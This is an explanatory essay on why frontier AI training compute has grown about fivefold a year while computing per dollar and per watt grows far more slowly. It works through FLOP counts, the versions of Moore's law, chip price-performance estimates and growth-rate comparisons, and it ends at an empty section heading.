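# Training compute, Moore's law and investment: why the best AI models improve faster than the hardware most products run on

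## Training a model, running it, and what Moore's law says

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to create an AI model. For frontier language models, here meaning the few with the most training compute at their release, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Hardware has improved far more slowly. Estimates of the yearly growth in the computing that a dollar buys range from about a third to a half. Developers have covered most of the difference by spending more.

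A company with rich investors can spend several times as much on training each year for a while. A carmaker can hardly fit each year's model with a computer several times as expensive as last year's, and a free online service cannot spend several times as much on each answer. Phones and robots are also limited by battery, heat and memory. People who watch the best models may therefore expect too much, too soon, from products with tighter limits. The question here is whether they do, and stating it precisely takes a little arithmetic.

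### Counting the arithmetic

Calculation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. "Compute" can mean an amount of calculation, in FLOP, or the capacity to do it, in FLOP per second. These differ as distance differs from speed, but they are often confused because their abbreviations are nearly identical. Some papers use a third unit, the petaflop-day, which is the amount of calculation a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does in a day, about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

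A language model consists mostly of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine its output, and often has billions of them. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; for OpenAI's models, a token averages about three quarters of a word. During training, a program runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It does this over billions or trillions of tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) notes that developers can typically afford to train a very large model only once.

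Running the finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed during inference. The computer calculates one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Every use of the model requires this computation again.

Two approximations cover both cases. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens in training:

- Running takes about 2 × N FLOP per token.
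- Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP in all.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave both counts for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Running the model takes two operations per parameter for each token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the token passes through. Training takes six, two for this forward pass and four for a backward pass that works out how the error depends on each parameter. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows why the backward pass takes twice as much computation. At each layer, the computer has to find how the error changes with the layer's parameters and also with its inputs, so that it can carry the calculation back to the previous layer. Each of these is a matrix multiplication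 as large as the one in the forward pass.

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens for the 2022 paper just mentioned. Training it took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Running it takes 2 × 70 billion, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so an answer of 500 tokens (somewhat under 400 words) takes 7 × 10¹³ FLOP. Training therefore took as much computation as generating 8.4 billion such answers.

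Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. Real workloads run well below the peak because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) assumes 10% of peak for inference and gives 30–50% as common in training. A thousand H100s running at 40% of peak would take about 17 days to train Chinchilla, and one H100 running at 10% would take about 0.7 seconds to produce the answer.

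Training takes a thousand chips seventeen days and an answer takes one chip 0.7 seconds, but popular services answer a great many questions. ChatGPT's users were sending a billion messages a day by early 2025. If each message drew a 500-token answer from a model of Chinchilla's size, inference would use more compute than the whole training run within nine days. A company that serves the public may therefore accept less efficient training to keep N small, because N determines how much compute each answer takes. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens takes exactly as much compute to train as Chinchilla and a tenth as much to run. It would probably be a worse model, since the 2022 paper found that the best use of a fixed training budget is around 20 tokens per parameter. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for the training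 budget, and developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter when they want a model that is cheap to run.

The approximations leave out most of the arithmetic in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the text. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of attention's arithmetic to the rest as the text's length in tokens divided by eight times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token inside it). With a width of about 8,000, attention takes more arithmetic than everything else only beyond about 64,000 tokens. One can therefore ignore it for a chat message, but not for an agent working through a large body of code.

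Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, N in both formulas should be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, does arithmetic with only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token but needs memory for all of them, a difference that matters on a phone.

In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model generates answers and a program adjusts the model's parameters according to how well the answers score. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each token, another to evaluate it with a reference copy of the model, and the usual six FLOP per parameter for the adjustment. Each forward pass takes two FLOP per parameter, so the total is ten FLOP per parameter for each token if the reference copy is the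 same size as the model.

Developers often publish neither N nor D, so outsiders estimate training compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that peak achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, which sets out the rules for its database of models, gives even "confident" estimates a margin of a factor of three either way. An error of that size matters less for a trend in which compute grows ten-thousandfold than for a single model. The estimates also omit the experiments and abandoned models that precede a released model. Epoch AI reports that companies use many times as much compute on these as on final training runs.

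### Moore's law and its four meanings

Gordon Moore's original observation was narrower than what is now called Moore's law and concerned the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest. If a chip has too few components, each bears a large share of the fixed cost, but if it has too many, defects ruin too many chips. Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company, put the cheapest number at about 50 in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He saw that it had roughly doubled every year and expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would give 65,000 components by 1975.

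The forecast turned out right to within a factor of about two. By then Moore had co-founded Intel, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) he examined what had caused the growth. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, but annual doubling required about 65,000-fold, which left a factor of about 100. Moore credited this to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning mostly that designers had stopped wasting space between components. He thought cleverness could add perhaps another factor of four. Because so little of that gain was left, he expected the pace to slow by the end of the decade to a doubling every two years, which is the version of Moore's law most people now quote.

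The phrase soon came loose from both papers. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, follows it through the 1980s, when people took it to mean that transistors per chip double every 18 months, and into the 1990s, when it came to mean first processor power and then computing power at a fixed cost. Tuomi goes further and argues that the common versions never fitted the data. One need not settle that to see that the phrase covers at least four quantities:

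- transistors per chip, the nearest to what Moore counted;
- speed per chip, in FLOP per second;
- speed per dollar, or price-performance;
- speed per watt, or energy efficiency.

Suppose a new chip has twice the transistors and twice the speed of the old one, sells for twice the price, and draws one and a half times the power. Speed per watt is up by a third, but speed per dollar is unchanged. A buyer with a fixed budget gets the same total speed as before, with a lower electricity bill.

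For decades few people had reason to separate the four, because a smaller transistor was also faster and used less power. This rule is named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, by the chip-printing specialist Chris Mack in IEEE Spectrum, describes how it stopped holding in the early 2000s. Transistors had become so small that current leaked through them even when they were off, and engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes each second, have been flat since 2004, as Constantin notes in *The Transistor Cliff*. Chips kept getting faster largely by doing more calculations at the same time.

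The trend in cost per transistor is less clear. According to Constantin, it reached its lowest point in 2011. Mack, writing in 2015, said it was still falling, because the area of a transistor was shrinking by about 25% a year while finished silicon was getting only about 10% more expensive a year. The two accounts contradict each other about the years between. For a training budget, the relevant measure is speed per dollar rather than cost per transistor, because a chip designer can get more useful arithmetic out of the same number of transistors. For a car or a phone, speed per watt matters too.

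### Converting growth rates

People state growth in three ways, and the same trend can sound quick in one and sluggish in another. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, then:

- after t years it has multiplied by g to the power t;
- it doubles every log 2 ÷ log g years;
- it grows by log₁₀ g orders of magnitude a year, one order of magnitude being a factor of ten.

"Fivefold a year" means g = 5, and "49% a year" means g = 1.49.

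| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2.1 years | 0.15 | 1.4× | 2.7× | 5.4× |
| 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | 2.5× | 16× | 98× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 5× | 125× | 3,125× |

A rate of 1.4× a year is roughly Moore's two-year doubling and falls within the range of estimates for speed per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing at about 2.5× a year, and frontier training compute at 5×. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of less than four after one year and about 580 after five.

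Small differences between estimates of a growth rate also compound. Over five years, growth of 1.4× a year gives 5.4×, while 1.49× a year gives 7.3×. The version of Moore's law matters too. Over a decade, doubling every two years gives a factor of 32, doubling every 18 months gives about 100, and Moore's original yearly doubling gives about 1,000.

Growth factors multiply, so dividing out a known cause shows how much growth is left to explain. If training compute grows fivefold each year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, other causes must account for a yearly factor of about 3.6 (5 ÷ 1.4).

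### The argument

*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, discussed an OpenAI analysis that found the compute used by the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, compared with every 18 months to two years under Moore's law. The post's author had first taken this as a sign that powerful AI was closer than expected. The researcher Ryan Carey had answered that the compute a dollar buys was growing perhaps 4 to 12 times more slowly than the trend, and that firms were mostly investing more. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending.

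Applied to products, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Hardware improves slowly. The computing speed that a dollar buys grows by roughly a third to a half each year.
2. Frontier training compute grows fast, by about fivefold a year since 2020.
3. Money makes the difference. Developers of frontier models cover most of the gap between those two rates by spending more on each model.
4. Visible progress follows the frontier. The best models get most of the attention, and people form their sense of how fast AI is improving by watching them.
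5. Many products cannot follow the money. Their price, power supply or memory limits the compute they can use, and that limit rises at something like the pace of hardware.
6. Therefore, forecasts drawn from the frontier overshoot for those products: they promise a given level of performance earlier than the products will reach it.

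## How much more computing a dollar buys each year

The first step in the argument is that a dollar buys a third to a half more computing each year. The studies behind that range disagree mostly because they count different things.

### What the measure counts

Price-performance is a chip's peak speed divided by its purchase price, adjusted for inflation. An H100 that costs $26,000 and has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second gives about 38 billion FLOP per second per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses this definition and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. It covers graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images and now do most AI computing. The total computation a dollar buys grows at the same rate as price-performance if chips stay in service for the same length of time and run at the same fraction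 of their peak speed.

That fraction can change a lot. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally (2026), said in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* that six months of software work made the H100 chip 2.5 to 3 times faster on an industry benchmark. Peak speed per dollar does not include these gains.

Number formats also complicate the comparison. A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but halving them roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI therefore multiplies speed by the number of bits. The H100 scores 989 trillion × 16, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second, and it gets the same score with 8-bit numbers because its speed doubles. A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 gets about twice as many operations per dollar, in addition to any growth this measure shows.

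The correction is imperfect because it assumes that halving the number of bits doubles the speed. Nvidia's B300 runs 4-bit arithmetic at 3.1 times its 8-bit speed, so its score is about 50% higher at 4 bits than at 8.

### From 2023 to the end of 2025

Epoch AI applied the bit-adjusted measure to 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter it calculated

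performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The average weights each chip by how much buyers spend on it. If three quarters of the money goes to a chip that scores 1 and the rest to a chip that scores 2, the average is 1.25.

In constant 2025 dollars, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which is a doubling every 1.7 years.

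Little of that growth came before mid-2024, when performance per dollar was rising 6% a year. Buyers were spending most of their money on Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200, and the price of a given chip falls slowly. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, then grew from 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later, and performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year.

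Twelve quarters with one change of hardware generation are weak evidence for a trend. Comparing the first quarter with the last gives growth of about 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the early quarters were flat and the high ones were all at the end.

Two individual chips give a longer view. Nvidia's P100 came out in 2016 at $5,700. The GB300, a Blackwell chip that reached buyers in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and has roughly 200 times the bit-adjusted performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar. Over nine years this works out as follows:

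- performance: 200^(1/9) = 1.80, or 80% a year;
- price: 5.5^(1/9) = 1.21, or 21% a year;
- performance per dollar: 37^(1/9) = 1.49, or 49% a year.

The rate matches the fitted trend, but a GB300 costs about five times as much as a P100. A data centre that needs less computing can buy fewer GB300s, but a manufacturer that has room for only one chip and can spend only the price of a P100 can't buy a GB300.

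### Why other estimates are lower

Over a longer period the pace looks slower. Performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026.

An older estimate, by Grace (2017) of the research group AI Impacts, was lower still. Grace found that computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years over the previous couple of decades, but that the same drop now seemed to take about twelve. Yearly growth in computing per dollar had fallen from 78% to 21%. The full investigation, *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, used 32-bit speeds and what appeared to be launch prices, mostly for Nvidia and AMD graphics chips, and put the tenfold drop at 10 to 16 years. Grace warned that the data were a mess. The slowdown was probably real for general-purpose arithmetic,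 but the estimate did not reflect gains from dedicated circuits for AI arithmetic. Nvidia's first chips with such circuits came out only that year, and 32-bit speeds would not have shown their main advantage anyway.

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that a tenfold price drop takes 17 years for 32-bit operations, 10 years for 16-bit operations, and 5 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in one step. The computing a dollar buys on GPUs therefore grew by 15% to 58% a year over the same period, depending on the number format and type of operation.

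*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough long series, with trends fitted to chips released between 2007 and 2025. It counts each model once, however many units sold, and uses launch prices without adjusting for inflation. On this basis, the amount of 16-bit arithmetic a dollar buys grew 41% a year, which is not far from the 45% that Epoch AI's figure would be without its inflation adjustment.

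| Estimate | What it counts per dollar | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Bit-adjusted speed, weighted by spending | 49% |
| Epoch AI, since the early 2010s | Speed, across chip generations | 32% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed | 41% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 32-bit speed | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | Memory capacity | 9% |
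| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | Memory bandwidth | 8% |
| Grace, years before 2017 | 32-bit speed and a processor benchmark | 21% |

Growth estimates also depend on which chips are included. Del Sozzo and colleagues included only data-centre models because expensive products tend to get new features first. They note that some studies that also include desktop and workstation chips, and treat AI circuits separately, find growth in 16-bit speed 26 to 37 percentage points lower than theirs.

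Launch prices are easy to look up, but most AI chips have no single list price, and large customers negotiate. Epoch AI uses reported deals and executives' statements to estimate what buyers paid. It keeps each chip's estimated price fixed over time, except for the H100 and H200, so its estimates do not include later discounts on other chips.

Profit margins also blur the comparison. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys 5.9 times as much performance as one spent on an H100, partly because the TPU's price doesn't include Nvidia's profit. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) puts gross margins on GPUs in the mid-70s per cent. At 75%, a chip that sells for $40,000 costs $10,000 to make. If competition cut the margin to 50%, the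 price would halve and price-performance would double without any change to the chip. Such a cut could happen only once or twice, but it would outweigh a year or two of engineering progress.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the fall in costs at 30% a year, while Epoch AI has described leading chips as becoming 30% more cost-effective each year. These rates are easy to confuse, but a 30% fall in cost means that a dollar buys 43% more computing, not 30% more.

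In the table, the memory that a dollar buys grows by 8% or 9% a year, so it doubles every eight or nine years. A model has to fit in memory to run, and when it writes an answer for one user, the chip must read every active parameter from memory for each token. Peak arithmetic speed per dollar therefore overstates how much hardware has improved for that job.

### Where the gains come from

Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, broke down a 5,000-fold rise in the speed at which a single Nvidia chip runs AI models between 2012 and 2024:

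- shorter number formats, 32×;
- more complex instructions, 12.5×;
- better manufacturing, 3×;
- skipping zeros, 2×;
- more silicon in each chip, 2×.

The factors multiply to 4,800. A 5,000-fold rise over twelve years is slightly more than a doubling every year, whereas manufacturing alone would have given a rise of about 10% a year. These figures are per chip, and chips became much more expensive over the period, so they are a better guide to where the progress came from than to how fast computing per dollar improved.

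Shorter formats save so much energy because a chip multiplies two numbers by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the bits cuts the energy for a multiplication to about a quarter. Keeping the model accurate is difficult, though, because four bits can represent only 16 different values. Nvidia's 4-bit format gives each group of 16 numbers a shared scale factor, and the chip's designers also clip rare extreme values so that the available values lie where most of the numbers are. Dally says the resulting accuracy is close to that of 6 bits.

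The gain from using fewer bits per number is running out. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more remain before a number has a single bit. Epoch AI sees little or no room below the present formats. Dally disagrees, noting that coding tricks can store a value in less than one bit on average, but he concedes that the next step will be harder than the earlier ones.

Complex instructions also saved energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. A chip must fetch and decode each instruction and collect the numbers it needs before it can calculate anything. On Dally's figures this takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), against 1.5 for one multiplication and addition, so the overhead used 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two small matrices, performing 128 operations at once on circuits called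 tensor cores. In current GPUs the overhead is about 11%. Removing it entirely would save only about a tenth of the energy, so this method can't provide another 12.5× gain.

For a chip to skip zeros, a developer must first set two of every four parameters to zero and retrain the model so that the others compensate. The chip then leaves out the multiplications by zero. A sparser pattern might bring another gain, but each pattern gives its gain only once, and only for models that fit it.

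Packaging, by contrast, can still improve. A Blackwell GPU joins two pieces of silicon, each as large as the printing equipment allows, with a connection fast enough for them to work as one chip, and engineers can join more than two. But twice the silicon costs roughly twice as much to make, so this raises speed per chip more than speed per dollar. Packaging lowers cost mainly when several small pieces replace a large one, because a defect then ruins less silicon.

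Manufacturing improvements can also recur, for as long as transistors keep shrinking. Here the trouble is cost.

### Transistors that no longer get cheaper

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a length, such as 28 or 5 nanometres, though the names no longer match any real measurement. Or-Bach, whose company develops stacked chips, argued in 2014 that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling at 28 nanometres. Google's Milind Shah supported this at an engineering conference in 2023 with data showing that the cost stayed flat from one generation to the next. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the same data as showing a rise since 2012.

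In Bajarin's 2026 model, the cost of making a billion transistors for a large AI chip rises from about $5.40 with the 5-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, to about $11 with its coming A16 process. Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than in the exact figures, and the model's inputs are disputed. In October 2025, after rumours that a wafer (the disc of silicon from which chips are cut) would cost 50% more at 2 nanometres than at 3, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relayed a report that the increase would be only 10–20%. With that smaller increase, the cost per transistor could still fall slightly if the new process fits over 20% more working transistors on a wafer.

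Designers have made up for this by getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers, and matrix instructions reduce the share of the chip's work that goes to overhead. The 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar therefore depends more on new designs and less on the shrinking that used to make every chip cheaper.

### Is Moore's law over?

Physical limits and rising factory costs both support this view. Constantin cites an estimate that a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, cannot get much shorter than 4 or 5 nanometres before random heat starts to flip it, and a forecast that printing with light will reach its limit around 2029. Or-Bach says the cells of SRAM, the fast memory on the chip itself, have already stopped shrinking. Bajarin estimates that building capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs about $16 billion for 5 nanometres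 and $28–30 billion for the newest processes. Dally, whose company depends on those factories, calls Moore's law "largely dead".

Dally does not conclude that progress is over. Nvidia promotes "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* gives Huang's version as a 25-fold improvement every five years, or 90% a year. Constantin was worried about transistors but thought stacked designs could raise their density at least tenfold by 2030, and special-purpose chips could provide up to another tenfold increase in speed. Bajarin argues that AI companies will keep buying expensive chips because they care about the whole system's output per watt and per dollar.

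Del Sozzo and colleagues rightly object that Huang's law compares 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones, which nearly doubles the apparent growth rate. When they compare only 16-bit speeds, they find that speed per chip grew by 62% a year. That is still faster than Moore's two-year doubling, but it includes a one-time gain from the introduction of tensor cores.

The two camps mostly agree about the past but differ over what will replace the gains that designers have used up. Without shorter number formats and complex instructions, Dally's 5,000-fold rise shrinks to about 12-fold, or 23% a year per chip, before accounting for rising prices. In 2024 slides, Dally forecast another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better formats, sparsity and data movement, but gave no date. If that took twelve years, it would add 21% a year. Sustaining growth of 40% or 50% a year per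 dollar into the 2030s therefore requires inventions that nobody has yet demonstrated, or lower profit margins. Sustaining it for the next few years requires less, because Blackwell's successors can still use more advanced packaging and manufacturing.

### Computing per watt

A device that runs on a battery, or has no room for a large fan, can use only a limited number of watts. Its speed is that limit multiplied by the chip's efficiency, so a cheaper chip doesn't help if it runs hotter.

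Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that energy efficiency doubles every two years and puts the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second per watt. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29% a year. In the overview's own example, the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year. For complete AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports 34% a year, almost all of it from better chips. A range of 30% to 40% a year seems fair, which would multiply efficiency by 3.7 to 5.4 over five years.

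Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the fastest chip of each year has improved by 55% a year since 2007, but that period includes the one-time jump from tensor cores. Data-centre chips also became faster by drawing more power. The rated draw of Nvidia's top model rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Phones can't increase their power draw in this way, and cars can do so only to a limited extent.

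Moving data uses more energy than arithmetic does. By Dally's rule of thumb, reading a word from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits takes about 5 picojoules, reading it from across the chip takes 50, and reading it from a separate memory chip takes about ten times as much again. A language model on a phone is usually too big for the memory on the processor, so most of its parameters have to be read from a separate chip for every token. Among the top data-centre chips, memory bandwidth per watt has grown by only 19% a year, which doubles it in about four years. If mobile hardware behaves similarly, a battery-powered device that writes text for one person will improve at a rate closer to 19% a year than to 40%, unless its model gets smaller or stores its parameters in fewer bits.

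## How fast the compute behind the best models has grown

The second step of the argument is an estimate that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. Since 2018, estimates have ranged from under 1.3-fold to more than tenfold a year. Researchers disagreed mostly because they counted different models and started from different dates.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

The steepest and best-known estimate comes from OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), which looked at 15 prominent results that had used a lot of compute for their time. Training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. That is a doubling every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold a year. Doubling every two years would have produced only about a sevenfold rise.

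OpenAI estimated each system's compute by counting operations or by using the hardware's speed and the training time, and used both methods where it could. A forward pass through AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, and each step is two FLOP. Training takes three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass, and AlexNet's developers ran 1.2 million images through the network 90 times, which gives a total of about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The developers also reported training for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, the total is again about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

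Faster chips explained only part of the rise. Before 2012, few researchers in the field used GPUs. Between 2012 and 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 large projects used 10 to 100. After that, new training methods let many more chips work on one model at the same time. OpenAI attributed the rise mainly to parallel computing and a willingness to pay for it. It later extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012.

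### An objection, and a longer record

Alex Lyzhov argued in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Keeping up with the trend would have required a model trained with about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3.

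*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Training compute doubled about every 21 months up to 2010, close to Moore's law. From 2010 on, training compute for most models doubled every 5.7 months, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 9 months. A small group of very large models, nearly all from big companies, appeared in late 2015 and used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. Compute within that group doubled every 9.9 months.

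The separation between ordinary and very large models is the weakest part of this work. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large models by eye and then looked for a statistical threshold that would reproduce their choice. They say they are not confident in the distinction. The change around 2010 is better supported, because it appears whether or not one separates the groups.

### Why the answers differ

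For the period OpenAI studied, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, the larger collection gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's estimate for those years was about right. Extending the period to early 2022 lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months.

Sevilla and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that a single trend slowed down. The other is that companies began a separate class of very expensive projects in 2015, and OpenAI's line was too steep because it ran from ordinary models to expensive ones. They prefer the second explanation because the compute used to train ordinary models grew at the same pace before and after 2016.

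The outlier AlphaGo Zero made growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, because OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise ended with it and Lyzhov's comparison started from it. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI measured growth with and without AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master, using models that ranked in the top ten by training compute at their release. Compute grew 3.3-fold a year after 2018 with the two models included and 4.2-fold without them. Epoch AI leaves them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which makes them a poor guide to other models.

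The compute figure for AlphaGo Zero is in doubt. A 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI's table of notable models now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 200 times less. The table's notes give no reason for the change, but it might come from leaving out the simulated games. With the lower figure, compute rose about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and doubled every 5.8 months, almost exactly the pace that Sevilla and colleagues found for ordinary models.

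Training compute grew quickly in the early years even without the Go program, so that program doesn't explain the whole 3.4-month doubling time. In 2016 Google trained 12,800 candidate networks in an automated search for better image-recognition networks. Epoch AI's table puts the search at 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which means compute had doubled about every four months since AlexNet. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that researchers at first used far less computing than they could have and caught up quickly once larger models proved worthwhile. Beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed.

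Language models went through a similar catching-up phase. The compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but they started far below the largest game-playing and vision systems. After they caught up around mid-2020, compute growth among the ten largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year.

| Estimate | Models counted | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
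|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prominent results | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Lyzhov | Single largest run | 2018–2021 | Over 3 years | Under 1.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary milestone models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | Top ten, without AlphaGo | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI | Top five language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5× |

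The bottom row is the current headline figure, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. Its 2024 analysis recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary, partly because several ways of dividing the data gave similar rates. Training compute for the top models had grown about fivefold a year at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and about sevenfold at Meta. Our World in Data now gives 4.3-fold a year for all notable models since 2010. Growth of four to five times a year therefore seems a fair description of 2018 to 2024, and the estimate doesn't depend much on the source.

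### Faster chips, more chips, longer runs

Of the factors that multiply to give a run's compute, Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to three, for top-ten models since 2018:

- chip speed: 1.41× a year;
- number of chips: 1.69× a year;
- training time: 1.53× a year.

Multiplied together, these three trends give growth of 1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 = 3.6× a year. Estimated directly from the same data, training compute grew 4.2× a year. The two results differ because developers disclose different details for different models, so each trend is based on a different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year, in line with the direct estimate. The fraction of peak speed that chips achieve also seems to have risen, by about 1.1× a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out of the calculation.

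Because the factors multiply, one finds their shares by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of the three rates are 0.344, 0.525 and 0.425, and they add up to 1.294. Dividing each by the total gives:

- chip speed: 0.344 ÷ 1.294 = 27%;
- number of chips: 0.525 ÷ 1.294 = 41%;
- training time: 0.425 ÷ 1.294 = 33%.

The shares add to 101% because of rounding, and they vary somewhat with the choice of models. Among the top five models rather than the top ten, the number of chips accounts for nearly half the growth. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6× a year.

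The 1.41 is the yearly gain in speed per chip. It falls within the range of estimates for the yearly gain in computing per dollar, 1.3 to 1.5, but it doesn't account for the rising price of chips. Nvidia's price rose by about 21% a year after inflation between the P100 and the GB300, so part of the 27% share for chip speed also reflects spending.

The other two factors are more chips (1.69 times as many each year) and longer training runs (1.53 times as long). Together they require about 2.6 times as much chip time each year, all of which developers have to buy or rent. Training runs can't keep getting longer for ever, and Epoch AI warns that compute growth could slow after 2027 if they stop doing so. Neither factor is much use in a car, where the time available to decide whether to brake doesn't grow each year.

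*Slowdown After 2028* instead measures the total speed of the leading training cluster. By its estimates, GPT-4 was trained on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2022, and the largest models of 2024 on about 100,000 H100s. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. That is a 160-fold rise in speed over four years, or 3.55× a year, before any change in training time. The number of chips grew about 2.1× a year, and the speed of each chip grew 1.7×. Both rates are higher than Epoch AI's, as expected, because the comparison follows only the leading cluster and its newest chips.

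### Estimating what developers don't disclose

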